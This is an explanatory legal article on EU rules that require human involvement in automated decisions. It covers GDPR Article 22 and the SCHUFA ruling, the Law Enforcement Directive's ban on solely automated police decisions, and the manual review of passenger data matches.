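# Human oversight of automated decisions in EU law: the Law Enforcement Directive, the Digital Services Act and the Platform Work Directive

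## Why EU law requires people in automated decisions

Several EU laws require a person to take some part in decisions that organisations make with automated systems. The best known is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's general law on personal data. The AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) has its own rules on human oversight, most of which apply from December 2027. Three more laws cover particular fields, and any of them can affect an ordinary person.

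Police take an airline passenger aside because software has matched her booking to a risk profile. The Law Enforcement Directive (Directive (EU) 2016/680), which covers personal data handled by police and criminal justice authorities, limits what they may do on the basis of that match. A platform's software removes a video that a user has uploaded. The Digital Services Act (Regulation (EU) 2022/2065), which sets out the duties of online intermediaries, entitles him to a written explanation of the decision (a statement of reasons) and to a complaint procedure that the platform may not leave to software alone. A delivery app blocks a courier's account for suspected fraud. The Platform Work Directive (Directive (EU) 2024/2831), which covers the working conditions and personal data of people who work through digital labour platforms, requires a human to make that decision.

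The Digital Services Act is a regulation, which applies in every member state as it stands, so the user can rely on it directly. The Law Enforcement Directive and the Platform Work Directive are directives, which set a result and leave each member state to adopt national law that achieves it, a step known as transposition. The courier therefore depends on whatever statute the national parliament has passed to meet the Platform Work Directive's deadline of 2 December 2026. If it has passed nothing, the courier is in a weak position, because the Court of Justice of the European Union (the Court of Justice), which gives binding interpretations of EU law, has long held that a directive cannot by itself impose duties on a private company. National courts must still interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can. The traveller is in a stronger position because her opponent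 is the state, and a person can invoke a clear and unconditional provision of a directive against the state once the transposition deadline has passed.

### Article 22 GDPR

The idea behind all these rules goes back at least to a French statute of 1978, which forbade courts to base a judgment of someone's conduct on an automated profile alone. The EU's Data Protection Directive of 1995 turned the idea into a general right. When the European Commission explained its draft of that directive in 1992, it worried that a computer's result looks so objective that the official who receives it may give it too much weight and stop exercising responsibility. Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency of people to defer to a machine's output even when it is wrong.

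Article 22 GDPR, which replaced the 1995 provision in 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to certain automated decisions. It applies when three conditions are all met: there is a decision, it is based solely on automated processing, and it has legal effects for the person or affects them in a similarly significant way. Automated processing includes profiling, which is the automated use of personal data to evaluate or predict things about a person. Recitals, the numbered passages in a law's preamble, help interpret the law but create no duties by themselves. Recital 71 gives two examples of decisions covered by Article 22: the automatic refusal of an online credit application, and online recruitment without any human intervention.

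Three exceptions allow an organisation to make a solely automated decision: when the decision is necessary to enter into or perform a contract with the person, when EU or national law authorises it, and when the person has given explicit consent. Stricter limits apply when the decision uses sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnic origin.

The safeguards depend on which exception applies. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least offer human intervention (a person stepping into the individual decision) and let the individual give their point of view and contest the outcome. Where a law authorises the automated decision, that law must set out its own "suitable measures", and Article 22 does not list human intervention among them. A legislature can therefore authorise full automation in some field and choose other protections, which leaves much to the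 sector-specific laws.

Human involvement has two roles in Article 22. If a person takes part before the decision, the article does not apply, because the decision no longer rests solely on automated processing. For decisions the article does cover, human intervention afterwards is one of the safeguards. Organisations therefore have an incentive to place an employee between the software and the customer, even if the employee only clicks "confirm", because this lets them avoid the article, including its duty to offer a proper review later. Much of the case law and guidance is directed at preventing this.

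### SCHUFA: when a score is the decision

The first case on Article 22 to reach the Court of Justice concerned credit scoring in Germany (Biber 2024, *Between Humans and Machines*). A bank had refused a loan to a person known in the court papers as OQ, after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a large German credit agency. OQ asked SCHUFA what data it held and how it had reached the score. SCHUFA disclosed the score and described its method in outline, but withheld the weighting of the factors as a trade secret. It also argued that it only supplied scores and that the banks made the decisions.

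The Court rejected that argument in December 2023, in case C-634/21. It read "decision" broadly to include the calculation of the score, and relied on the German court's finding that the bank refused a consumer loan in almost all cases where the score was low. Where a lender "draws strongly" on the score, giving it a determining role, producing the score is itself the automated decision. The Court also settled an old dispute by holding that Article 22, though worded as a "right", is in principle a prohibition that applies without anyone having to object.

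The Court's main reason was that applicants could otherwise be left without an explanation of their scores. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the logic behind the score to OQ, because it would have made no decision. The bank could not explain it either, because it did not know how SCHUFA calculated the score. Under the Court's reading, SCHUFA has the duty to explain.

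The judgment leaves the threshold vague. "Almost all cases" described the facts in Germany, and the Court set no percentage above which reliance on a score counts as strong. It also did not explain what a loan officer would have to do for the score to be only one input among several. But the reasoning applies well beyond banking. Any organisation that buys a risk score, a fraud flag or a ranking from a supplier and nearly always acts on it now has to ask whether the supplier has in effect made the decision.

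### When a person's involvement counts

The EU's data protection authorities issued guidelines on automated decisions in 2017 and revised them in 2018, through a joint body then called the Article 29 Working Party and now the European Data Protection Board. They wrote that an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. The person involved must have the authority and competence to change the decision, must consider all the relevant data, and must have some actual influence on the result. Someone who routinely applies whatever the system produces does not count. EU lawyers call a decision without this kind of involvement solely automated, even if an employee's name is on the file.

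The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied similar reasoning in April 2023, in cases that drivers had brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. According to Biber, the court treated several processes as automated decisions: assigning rides, calculating prices, rating drivers, computing fraud probability scores and deactivating accounts on suspicion of fraud. Uber said that employees examined the fraud cases before it deactivated anyone, but the court was not persuaded that their involvement was much more than symbolic.

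The guidelines and SCHUFA can lead to different conclusions about the same decision. In the guidelines, the authorities look mainly at what the reviewer may do, knows and reads. In SCHUFA, the Court of Justice looked at the outcomes and how closely they followed the score. A loan officer with full authority, good training and the complete file might still follow the score 98 times in 100. This officer passes the authorities' test on paper, but under SCHUFA the score might still be the decision. The officer may be right to follow a very good score, or may be showing automation bias. An outsider cannot tell which from the rate of agreement alone, and neither the guidelines nor the judgment offers a way to find out.

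### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

The wording of Article 22 may change under the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU data law that the Commission proposed on 19 November 2025. Under the proposal, a decision with legal or similarly significant effects "may be based solely on automated processing" only in the three situations that are now the exceptions. A decision could also count as necessary for a contract "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise than by solely automated means". People would keep the right to obtain human intervention, state their view and contest the outcome.

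EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that this change turns a prohibition with limited exceptions into a permission with conditions. It also expects automated decisions to become the default in areas such as employment and credit, with human intervention becoming a formality. The first objection seems weaker than the second. A rule that allows automated decisions "only where" one of three conditions holds still forbids them in all other cases, and the present text has had much the same effect since the SCHUFA judgment. Dropping the word "right" could affect how people invoke the article, but the list of permitted cases stays the same.

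Under the authorities' guidelines, an automated decision is not "necessary" for a contract if other effective and less intrusive means would achieve the same goal. A firm has to show why people could not reasonably do the work, for instance because it receives tens of thousands of job applications. The new contract clause would remove most of that burden. A lender with a few dozen applications a week and staff to read them could automate all the decisions, as long as *some* decision on each application was necessary for the contract. People would then be involved mainly when a customer complained about a decision.

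The member states, which negotiate in the Council, have wavered over amending Article 22. In March 2026 EDRi, in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), welcomed a Council compromise text that appeared to leave the article's structure alone. By June an amendment was back. A leaked draft, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), appears to restore the phrase "right not to be subject to a decision" while keeping the looser contract test. Its Recital 38 adds that where several automated solutions are equally effective, the organisation should use the less intrusive one, a much weaker requirement than having to consider whether a person could decide instead.

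The governments settled their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, as the Council of the EU announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026). Its treatment of Article 22 has drawn little attention. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* covers the main GDPR changes, on the definition of personal data, biometric verification and AI training, but does not mention automated decisions. The June draft is therefore only a clue to the governments' thinking. Negotiations cannot start until the European Parliament also has a position. In *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, Rijo (2026) reports that Parliament had none in late October and counts more than 1,000 amendments there. The companion proposal to amend the AI Act moved much faster and was finally adopted on 29 June 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, a service that tracks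 legislation.

The 2018 wording of Article 22 still applies for now. The June draft does not list the Law Enforcement Directive, the Digital Services Act or the Platform Work Directive among the laws to amend, so their own requirements would remain in place if the GDPR changed.

### Four positions for a person

"Human involvement" covers very different jobs, and the EU laws do not use consistent terms for them. Asking where the person stands in relation to the decision helps distinguish them.

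A person can *take the decision*. Software may gather facts or suggest an answer, but there is no decision to confirm or overturn until the person makes one. The Platform Work Directive requires a person to take the decision to block a courier's account.

A person can *check an output before it takes effect*. The system has produced a result, such as the match on the traveller's booking, but the authorities may not act on it until someone has checked it.

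In *review on complaint*, a person examines a decision after someone objects to it, such as a user whose video has already been removed. Human intervention under Article 22 of the GDPR usually works this way too.

Finally, a person can *supervise the system*, watching how it performs over many cases, with the power to correct, override or stop it. This is human oversight in the sense of Article 14 of the AI Act, and the supervisor may never examine an individual case. Human review always concerns a particular decision or output, either before it takes effect or after a complaint.

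An older scheme, from the expert group that advised the Commission on AI ethics in 2019, uses the terms human *in the loop*, *on the loop* and *in command*. It fits the legislation less well because "in the loop" covers both the person who decides and the person who checks, and because it has no separate term for complaint review, which the Digital Services Act emphasises most.

People in each position catch different mistakes. A checker sees every case the system flags, so the workload grows with the number of flags, but doesn't see the cases the system wrongly passes over. A complaint reviewer sees only the cases of people who know about the decision and have the energy to challenge it, so errors in everyone else's cases stand. A supervisor can notice patterns that no single file reveals, such as a fraud model blocking couriers with foreign names twice as often as others, but noticing the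 pattern does not unblock anyone's account. Deciding and checking are also harder to tell apart in practice than on paper. An employee who accepts a recommendation with one click has formally taken the decision, but after SCHUFA the recommendation may itself be the decision.

Organisations often place people at several points in a decision process, and those people can disagree. In May 2023 a Pakistani politician gave a speech in parliament that called for the hanging of public officials, including himself. Meta's systems flagged a video of it on Facebook 45 times as possible incitement. One of two human reviewers found a violation and the other did not. Specialists at the company then decided to leave the video up, and in 2024 Meta's Oversight Board, the semi-independent body that hears selected cases, agreed with them. Involving more people improved the process here, but either of the first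 two reviewers would have satisfied a rule that required only "a human reviewer".

### What the person is for

Whether human involvement works depends on its purpose, which legislators seldom state. Three American law professors, Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price, classified the possible purposes in *Humans in the Loop* (2022). The obvious one is correction, where a person catches errors and bias in the system's output. Resilience means that a person can take over or shut the system down when it fails. Justification means giving reasons that make a decision legitimate to the people it affects. Dignity is a person's interest in having a human being, and not only a machine, deal with their case. Accountability means that somebody answers for the result.

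Their list also includes four less familiar roles. A person can be a stand-in who satisfies a regulation or represents human values in the process. A person can add friction, deliberately slowing a system that would otherwise act too fast. Some people serve as "warm bodies" to preserve human jobs. Others act as an interface, helping users deal with the system.

A review can serve one of these purposes without serving another. Suppose a courier's manager listens carefully, explains the evidence and confirms a block that was wrong. The courier has had a hearing and perhaps reasons, but no correction. A technician who repairs a faulty fraud model without speaking to any courier may correct thousands of cases, but does not treat any courier as a person who deserves an answer. Error rates hardly matter if the aim is dignity, but if the aim is correction, the law should take account of error rates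 with and without the reviewer, and allow for the fact that a poor reviewer can make an accurate system worse.

A person can justify a decision only with reasons that he or she can find. Biber cites a 2020 judgment in which the District Court of The Hague repeated a warning that an official who does not understand why a self-learning system has linked two facts cannot properly justify a decision that relies on the link. The official can sign and communicate the decision but cannot supply the missing reasons, which is one argument for placing some duties on whoever builds the system as well as on the official who uses it.

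The importance of each purpose also varies from law to law. The legal scholars Rachel Griffin and Erik Stallman argued in 2024 that the main aims under the Digital Services Act are to improve moderation systems and give users comprehensible reasons. They doubt that dignity or the protection of jobs is a strong reason for human involvement there, given the conditions in which many content moderators work. They also see little need to make a person accountable when the Act already has rules on liability and regulatory supervision. Their argument is harder to apply to a traveller flagged by an automated match at an airport, because the police can detain her and she has a strong claim to an officer who can explain why and answer for it if the match was false.

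## The ban on solely automated decisions in policing and criminal justice

Article 11 of the Law Enforcement Directive, headed *Automated individual decision-making*, is the policing counterpart of Article 22 GDPR. Its first paragraph bans solely automated decisions that have an adverse legal effect on a person or significantly affect them, unless a law authorises the decision and gives the person at least a right to human intervention. The second paragraph restricts the use of sensitive data in such decisions, and the third bans discriminatory profiling. The Court of Justice does not appear to have ruled on Article 11, so lawyers have to interpret it from its text, the recitals, a 2017 opinion of the data protection authorities and judgments on related provisions.

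### Which authorities and which decisions

The member states had to write the ban into national law by May 2018. That law binds police, prosecutors, criminal courts, prison services and private bodies entrusted by national law with public powers when they use personal data to prevent, investigate or prosecute crime or to carry out sentences. Both the body and its purpose must qualify, so the GDPR applies instead to a police force that uses software to shortlist job applicants and to a bank that keeps customer records in case investigators ask for them.

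The Directive does not cover national security, but the boundary is unclear. *Criminal justice profiling and EU data protection law* (Lynskey, 2019) gives the example of the French *gilets jaunes* protests, where a government could argue that policing a political rally is a matter of national security. In a contribution to the Commission's evaluation of the Directive, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2026) also reported doubts about whether the Directive covers police work unrelated to crime, such as saving a suicidal person or dealing with a car crash.

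The Directive does not define "decision". The decision must at least rest on personal data, and it can be unclear whether it does. Lynskey discusses PredPol, an American program that used the type, place and time of past crimes, but no names, to forecast where crimes would happen. She thought it likely, but not certain, that EU law would treat this information as personal data, since police use the forecasts to decide how to treat people in an area and could identify those present from camera footage or phone records. Even then, a resident might have to show that a forecast about her street had affected her in particular.

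The ban applies only if a decision has an "adverse legal effect" on the person or "significantly" affects them, so trivial effects do not count. The data protection authorities' *Opinion on some key issues of the Law Enforcement Directive (EU 2016/680)* (Article 29 Working Party, 2017), usually known as WP 258, gives examples. Increased surveillance or security measures are a typical adverse effect, and a passenger whom an airline turns away because of a blacklist is significantly affected.

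Article 22 GDPR covers any legal effect, good or bad. If software closes the file on a suspected burglar for lack of evidence, the suspect will welcome that legal effect, so it is not "adverse" to him. The decision might still significantly affect the victim, whose data are in the same file.

Recital 38 describes the ban as concerning decisions "evaluating personal aspects" of someone, but Article 11 has no such limit. When software issues a fine from a speed camera photograph, it does not evaluate the driver's character or habits, yet the fine fits the wording of Article 11 wherever speeding counts as a criminal offence. A recital cannot narrow the article it accompanies, so the wider reading should apply.

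### The exception and the right to human intervention

The EU or a member state can lift the ban with a law that authorises the automated decision and provides appropriate safeguards. *Directive (EU) 2016/680* (2016) has no exception for contracts or consent. It explains that a person whom the police can order to comply has no genuine and free choice.

The authorising law need not be an act of parliament. Recital 33 allows other legal rules if they are clear, precise and foreseeable, and if the national constitution permits it. Lynskey sees the exception as an easy way round the ban, because a state that wants an automated system can simply legislate for it. But people can at least challenge the legislation. In February 2023 the German Federal Constitutional Court held unconstitutional two state laws, in Hesse and Hamburg, that let the police analyse large pools of data automatically. Sachoulidou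 (2026) reports in *A Typology of Automated Law Enforcement Systems Under EU Law* that the court objected to powers so broad that police could use them without any identifiable danger. The court applied the German constitution, not Article 11, but a vaguely worded authorisation under Article 11 would meet the same objection in Germany.

The law must give the person "at least the right to obtain human intervention on the part of the controller" (the authority responsible for the processing). Lynskey, like WP 258, contrasts this with the GDPR, which also lists rights to express a view and contest the decision. The comparison slightly understates the Directive's protection, because those extra rights belong to the GDPR's contract and consent exceptions. The only exception the two instruments share is authorisation by law, and there only Article 11 of the Directive, not Article 22 of the GDPR,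 guarantees human intervention.

| | Article 22 GDPR | Article 11 of the Directive |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Worded as a right; in principle a prohibition, after SCHUFA | A prohibition that national law must contain |
| Effect on the person | Any legal effect, or a similarly significant one | An adverse legal effect, or a significant effect |
| Exceptions | Contract, explicit consent, authorisation by law | Authorisation by law |
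| Safeguards where a law authorises the decision | "Suitable measures", none named | At least human intervention |
| Giving a view and contesting | In the article, for contract and consent | In recital 38 only |
| Sensitive data | Explicit consent or substantial public interest, plus suitable measures | Suitable measures, plus the strict necessity test in Article 10 |
| Discriminatory profiling | No separate ban | Separate ban |
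| Telling people about automated decisions | Express duty elsewhere in the GDPR | No express duty |

Recital 38 adds that the person affected should receive specific information and be able to obtain human intervention, "in particular" to express a view, obtain an explanation or challenge the decision. WP 258 urges national legislators to put all of this into their laws. It also applies the authorities' GDPR standard for meaningful involvement to whoever intervenes, and specifies that the intervener must review anything the person affected has added.

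In *Article 29 Data Protection Working Party Opinion on the Law Enforcement Directive*, Quintel (2018) criticised the data protection authorities for not defining the scope or timing of human intervention. It could mean assessing the system before anyone uses it, or reviewing a decision after someone contests it. She also doubted that police forces would find staff who understand the algorithms, which are often protected as trade secrets or other intellectual property. She thought it might be excessive to expect an explanation and a chance to challenge the decision in every case, since only a non-binding recital mentions them.

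The Directive's text partly settles when the intervention must happen. A right to "obtain" intervention suggests that the affected person asks for it. Impact assessments, which the Directive uses to examine systems in advance, cannot replace the intervention because under recital 58 they cover systems and "not individual cases". A state can also require a check before the decision. But the text does not specify how soon the review must take place or whether the decision stays in force meanwhile, and Quintel's criticism holds on these points.

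A right that people must invoke is of little use if they don't know about the decision. The Directive does not expressly require authorities to tell people that they use automated decisions. WP 258 relies instead on a general duty to give further information where necessary, especially when the police collected the data without the person's knowledge. Member states may restrict that duty to protect investigations, where secrecy is most likely.

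### Sensitive data and discriminatory profiling

Paragraph 2 forbids automated decisions based on sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, health, religion or biometric identity, unless "suitable measures" protect the person. This is looser than the GDPR, but Article 10 of the Directive allows the police to use such data only where strictly necessary.

Paragraph 3 bans profiling that results in discrimination on the basis of sensitive data. Unlike the rest of the article, it applies to the profiling itself, so nobody has to identify a decision, and it does not require the process to be solely automated. A police force therefore cannot avoid the ban by having an officer review the profile before acting on it.

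The authorities concluded in WP 258 that national law may not authorise discriminatory profiling "under any circumstance". Recital 38 is less absolute because it refers to Article 52 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, which permits justified limits on rights. Quintel argued that the wording is misleading because EU law prohibits discriminatory profiling whatever type of data it uses.

The rules are hardest to apply when a system uses proxies for sensitive data. Durham police in England used a risk tool called HART, and two of its 34 inputs were forms of residential postcode. The campaign group Big Brother Watch traced the postcode data to a commercial product of the data broker Experian, with categories such as "Asian Heritage". Such a system can produce worse results for one ethnic group without containing anyone's ethnicity. Lynskey thought its use was at least indirectly discriminatory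 and asked whether it was compatible with paragraphs 2 and 3. The words "results in" in paragraph 3 support her because they refer to outcomes, but a claimant would need figures on those outcomes that normally only the police hold.

### A risk score before a police stop

In a hypothetical case, a system scores everyone in a local police database each day, from 0 to 100, on their risk of committing a burglary. An officer on patrol has the scores on her phone. She recognises a man with a score of 91 on his way home, stops him, searches his bag and finds nothing.

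The police are a competent authority, the data are personal, and a search on the street seems significant enough to fall under Article 11. Whether the ban applies therefore depends on what the officer contributed to the decision. If her orders are to stop anyone who scores above 80, she is carrying out a decision the system has already made. If she saw the man trying door handles and the score merely added to her suspicion, the decision is hers and the ban does not apply, even if the score was wrong.

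In the difficult case between these, she is free to ignore the score but stops the man because of it, with no other reason to suspect him. Formally, a person has made the decision. Under the authorities' standard for meaningful involvement, she had the power to decide otherwise but considered only the system's output. If she would have let the same man pass in the same street with a score of 12, the score was decisive. It was not quite the sole basis for the stop, however, since she might have let a man with a score of 91 pass if he had been pushing a pram.

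The system may also have made an earlier decision. If it puts high scorers on a list for closer surveillance and no one approves the entries, the man has already suffered what WP 258 treats as a typical adverse effect before any officer meets him. His lawyer might have a stronger case challenging the listing than the stop.

Human intervention comes too late to undo the stop. A reviewer can correct the score and take him off the list, which may prevent another stop, but the man has to ask for a review and may not know that a score exists. Sachoulidou notes that fair trial guarantees do not cover stops and searches before any criminal charge, so people whom the police stop but never charge have to rely much more on data protection law.

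### Whether SCHUFA applies to police scores

In SCHUFA, the Court held that a credit score was itself the automated decision when lenders drew strongly on it. If the same holds for police scores, the burglary score could be a decision even though an officer made the stop. The police would then need a law that authorises the scoring and provides a right to human intervention in the score.

The texts support this reading. Both articles refer to a decision "based solely on automated processing, including profiling", both instruments define profiling in the same words, and the EU adopted them on the same day in 2016. WP 258 accepts that guidance on the GDPR is relevant to the Directive, "albeit with important caveats". It would also be odd if a loan applicant had better protection from a score than someone the police can search.

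There are arguments against extending SCHUFA to police risk scores. The Court drew on a GDPR recital under which a decision "may include a measure", and recital 38 of the Directive lacks those words. The Court was also concerned about a gap in legal protection between the bank and the agency, whereas a police force that runs its own system can be held to account for both the score and the stop. The Directive also requires an adverse or significant effect, which arguably comes only from the officer's decision. Lynskey raised this possibility four years before the judgment, when she suggested that a HART score might be an interim decision at most.

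The arguments for applying SCHUFA to the Directive seem stronger. The missing words in recital 38 are a weak reason to give the same phrase two meanings, and the gap in protection reappears whenever the police buy scores from a company or receive them from another authority. The interim-decision argument is much like the one the Court rejected when the company SCHUFA said that only the banks made decisions.

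Proof would be harder, however. A bank receives an application and a score for every customer, so a court can find out how often it refuses those with low scores. A patrol, by contrast, meets only some of the people on its list. To learn how strongly officers draw on the score, a court would need to know how often they encountered people with high scores and did not stop them, but police forces rarely record those encounters.

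### Officers who defer to the score

On a literal reading, any human participation takes a decision outside the ban, even an officer's glance at a screen. WP 258 gives this reading some support, since it defines solely automated decision-making as deciding by technological means "without human involvement in the decision process".

Lynskey rejects this reading. She argues that if custody officers in Durham preferred, consciously or not, to leave risky decisions to HART, their decisions should count as automated in practice. The authorities' GDPR guidelines likewise treat decisions with fabricated human involvement as automated. In *Right not to be subject to automated decision making*, the UK regulator, the ICO, describes solely automated decisions with an adverse outcome as rare in law enforcement. An officer is nearly always involved at some point before an arrest or search. If that officer's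 presence were enough to take a decision outside the ban, Article 11 would apply to very few decisions.

If the ban covered only fully automated policing, an authority could comply by having an official approve each decision with a single click, and the detailed conditions for laws authorising automated decisions would hardly ever matter. This weakens the argument that legislators meant the ban to be that narrow.

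HART illustrates the risk of officers deferring to an automated forecast. Its developers built it from about 104,000 custody events in 2008–2012 to help officers decide which offenders could join a rehabilitation programme reserved for those at moderate risk. Its accuracy was 62.8 per cent in 2012. The developers designed it to overestimate risk more often than underestimate it, because they considered missing a dangerous offender the worse error. This design can be reasonable if an officer questions the result. But the developers acknowledged that if officers treated the forecast as decisive, they might treat an unacceptable number of low- and medium-risk people as high-risk.

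An outsider can seldom tell whether an officer questioned the result. Sachoulidou describes this problem in the AI Act's ban on predicting crime from profiling alone, which does not apply when a system supports a human assessment based on facts. She writes that users can always claim the system did not replace their judgment, and that nobody has any proof beyond the claim. Article 11 has the same weakness.

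The Directive does provide one source of evidence, because it requires police systems to log who consulted personal data, and the logs should make it possible to establish why. They could show that an officer opened only the score, or confirmed forty results in ten minutes. They would not show what she was thinking, but they would make it easier to test a claim that she had judged carefully. Someone has to examine the logs, however, and the EDPB found that 14 of the 27 national authorities reported insufficient IT resources and eight reported insufficient expertise in police technology. One said it was impossible to keep up with everything its police forces were trying out or using.

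### National versions of the ban

Because member states implement Article 11 through national law, people subject to the same kind of automated decision can have different rights in different countries. Section 54 of Germany's Federal Data Protection Act permits such a decision only where a legal provision allows it. The section does not mention human intervention, so a person has to look for that safeguard in the provision that allows the decision.

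Article 95 of the French Data Protection Act keeps the 1978 rule that courts may not base a judgment of someone's conduct on an automated evaluation of personality, even alongside other grounds. For other decisions, the French ban covers all legal effects, not just adverse ones, and lists no exception for decisions authorised by law. This makes it stricter than Article 11 of the Directive, which allows stricter national rules. But the ban covers only processing meant to predict or evaluate personal aspects, as in recital 38, so it would not cover the speed camera fine. On that point French law seems narrower than the Directive requires.

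The United Kingdom transposed the Directive in 2018, while it was still a member state. Its Data Protection Act required authorities to notify people in writing of a solely automated decision, and gave those people a month to ask for reconsideration or for a new decision with a human involved. The ICO's guidance also lists the right to express a view and to obtain an explanation. These rules set out how people could use their right more fully than the German ones did, but Parliament replaced them in 2025.

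Evaluations have found that implementation of the Directive as a whole is uneven. In its first report, in July 2022, the Commission praised a harmonised and high level of protection but regretted uneven transposition, as Agence Europe reported in *European Commission welcomes impact of Data Protection Law Enforcement Directive*. In *Evaluation of EU's Law Enforcement Directive shows implementation still fragmented and insufficient* (2026), EDRi presented harsher findings from a study it had commissioned of five member states. Poland's data protection authority told the EDPB that national law does not allow it to fine or even reprimand the police.

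The Commission planned its second report for May 2026, but the evaluation seems to have been unfinished in September, when the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights published *The Law Enforcement Directive* (2026) and presented its findings on all member states as a contribution to the EU-level assessment. The evaluation may contain little about Article 11. The EDPB grouped the regulators' replies to the Commission's questionnaire under fourteen headings, none of which is for automated decisions.

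### Individual assessment in the police biometrics cases

The Court of Justice has said more about the related question of how closely the police must look at each person before taking fingerprints, photographs or DNA. Two recent judgments concern Article 10, on sensitive data. Officers made the decisions in both cases, but the judgments are still relevant to what it means to assess an individual case.

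The first, case C-57/23 of November 2025, involved a Czech deputy minister convicted over a subsidy. The police had taken a DNA sample, photographs and fingerprints, which Czech law allows for anyone suspected of an intentional offence. As MediaLaws explains in *Case C-57/23 (Policejní presidium)*, the Court accepted the law because it provides that the police *may* collect the data, which leaves them to judge whether collection is strictly necessary. Relevant factors include the gravity of the offence, links to other proceedings and the person's criminal record. The Court added that the police cannot prove that they comply with the law by relying on internal rules that the public cannot see.

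In the second case, C-371/24, a climate activist in Paris gave the police his identity but refused to let them take his fingerprints and photograph. A French court acquitted him of organising the demonstration but fined him €300 for the refusal, according to eucrim's *ECJ Clarifies Limits on Police Collection of Suspects' Biometrics*. In March 2026 the Court of Justice (2026) held that reasonable suspicion alone does not show that collection is strictly necessary. National law must require the authority to assess this in each case and give sufficient reasons. A judge's later review cannot make up for missing reasons, because the person needs them to decide whether to go to court. A state may punish a refusal only if the collection was strictly necessary and the penalty is proportionate.

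The duty to give reasons may extend beyond biometrics. The Court based it partly on the right to an effective judicial remedy, in Article 54 of the Directive and Article 47 of the Charter, and that remedy is also available for breaches of Article 11. On this reasoning, a person subject to an automated police decision should learn the grounds for it, even though Article 11 does not mention an explanation. A score alone, such as 91, would be a poor explanation because it gives the person nothing to dispute.

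The strict necessity test does not extend as easily to other cases, because it applies to sensitive data, and a burglary score built from arrests and addresses may contain none. The Court also placed the duty to carry out the assessment on "the competent authority", without holding that a person must do it. Software could weigh the gravity of the offence and the criminal record separately for each suspect, and print reasons. If it did so without meaningful human involvement, the decision to take the fingerprints would fall under Article 11, and the police would need a law that authorised it and let the suspect request human intervention.

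## Checking every automated match by hand: air passenger data

In the biometrics cases, the Court of Justice left open whether software could carry out the individual assessment. The Passenger Name Record Directive, *Directive (EU) 2016/681 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), is clearer, requiring a person to review every match that software finds in air passenger data before the police may receive it. The Court has explained what a human check must consist of in more detail for this directive than anywhere else.

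A passenger name record (PNR) is the file an airline keeps on a booking. It lists the itinerary, contact and payment details, baggage and fellow travellers. Airlines must send these files to the authorities for all flights between the EU and other countries, and member states may require the same for flights within the EU. The authorities may use the data only against terrorism and a list of serious crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least three years.

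### From the booking to the airport

Suppose a woman pays cash for a last-minute flight to Brussels from a city that drug couriers often use. One or two days before departure, the airline sends her record to Belgium's passenger information unit. Each member state has such a unit, and only its staff can access the whole database.

The unit's software looks for the traveller in databases of wanted people and objects, such as the Schengen Information System, which police and border guards across Europe share. It also checks her booking against pre-determined criteria, which are rules that analysts base on earlier investigations. In its review of the Directive, the European Commission (2020) gives examples of warning signs: a travel agency that traffickers are known to use, a route that is longer and more expensive than necessary, or luggage that does not suit the length of the stay. The criteria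 can pick out people nobody suspected before. In one case, the police arrested a passenger carrying 4 kg of heroin whose booking matched criteria written after the arrest of other smugglers.

The woman's booking fits too, so the software reports a match. Under Article 6(5), someone at the unit must review it "by non-automated means" and decide whether an authority needs to act. The unit sends her data to the police, customs or another listed authority only if the reviewer confirms the match. That authority must then make its own assessment. Article 7(6) forbids it to take a decision only because of the automated processing if that decision would have an adverse legal effect on her or significantly affect her.

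This last rule resembles Article 11 of the Law Enforcement Directive, but it has no exception for decisions that national law authorises. The traveller also doesn't have to ask for human intervention or know that she needs it. One person checks the match and another decides whether to search her bags.

The passenger units and the receiving authorities may not be very independent of each other. The Commission found that most member states second staff to the units from the police and other receiving authorities. It welcomed the exchange of experience, which is a real advantage, but a reviewer who will return to the drugs squad next year may look at a booking much as the squad does.

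### What the review must contain

The Ligue des droits humains, a Belgian human rights organisation, challenged Belgium's passenger data law, and the Belgian Constitutional Court referred the case to the Court of Justice of the European Union. The Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber)* (2022), in case C-817/19, upheld the Directive but read many of its provisions narrowly. EDRi's *Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU's highest court* (2022) expresses regret that the Directive was upheld at all.

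The Court accepted that automated processing produces a "fairly substantial" number of false matches, so it held that the suitability of the whole system "essentially depends on the proper functioning" of the manual check that follows. The reviewer's legal role is therefore unusually important, because the state would have trouble justifying the mass processing if the review did not work.

Paragraphs 202 to 213 of the judgment set out what an effective review requires. Member states must lay down clear and precise rules to guide the staff who carry it out, so that the unit treats similar cases the same way. The unit must have objective criteria for checking whether the match concerns someone who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime, and whether the automated processing was free of discrimination. The reviewer must also check that the suspected offence has at least an indirect link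 with air travel.

The Court also ruled that the unit may not pass on a match if the review finds nothing in it that can give rise to a reasonable suspicion, or if staff have reason to believe that the processing led to discriminatory results. This is stricter than the Directive's test of whether an authority "needs to take action under national law".

It is unclear how much the reviewer must add to the software's finding. Uniform criteria protect passengers from the habits of individual reviewers. But a reviewer who only confirms the cash payment, the late booking and the route has repeated the software's test. If those three facts were enough for reasonable suspicion, the review would filter out almost nobody. The threshold makes more sense if the reviewer has to look for other facts about the traveller, including innocent explanations. The Court required the automated criteria to take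 account of exonerating as well as incriminating circumstances, so the reviewer should presumably have to consider both too.

One of the Commission's cases shows what such facts might be. The criteria suggested that a passenger was heading for a terrorist training camp. The passenger's travel history showed many earlier trips to the same place and attempts to hide the final destination, and investigators later confirmed involvement in a violent extremist organisation. Reviewers may now have less history to check because, as *A Directive altered beyond recognition*, a commentary on the judgment, points out, the Court also cut the retention period from five years to six months in ordinary cases. The shorter period protects the privacy of millions of travellers but removes some of the evidence that could support or dispel a suspicion.

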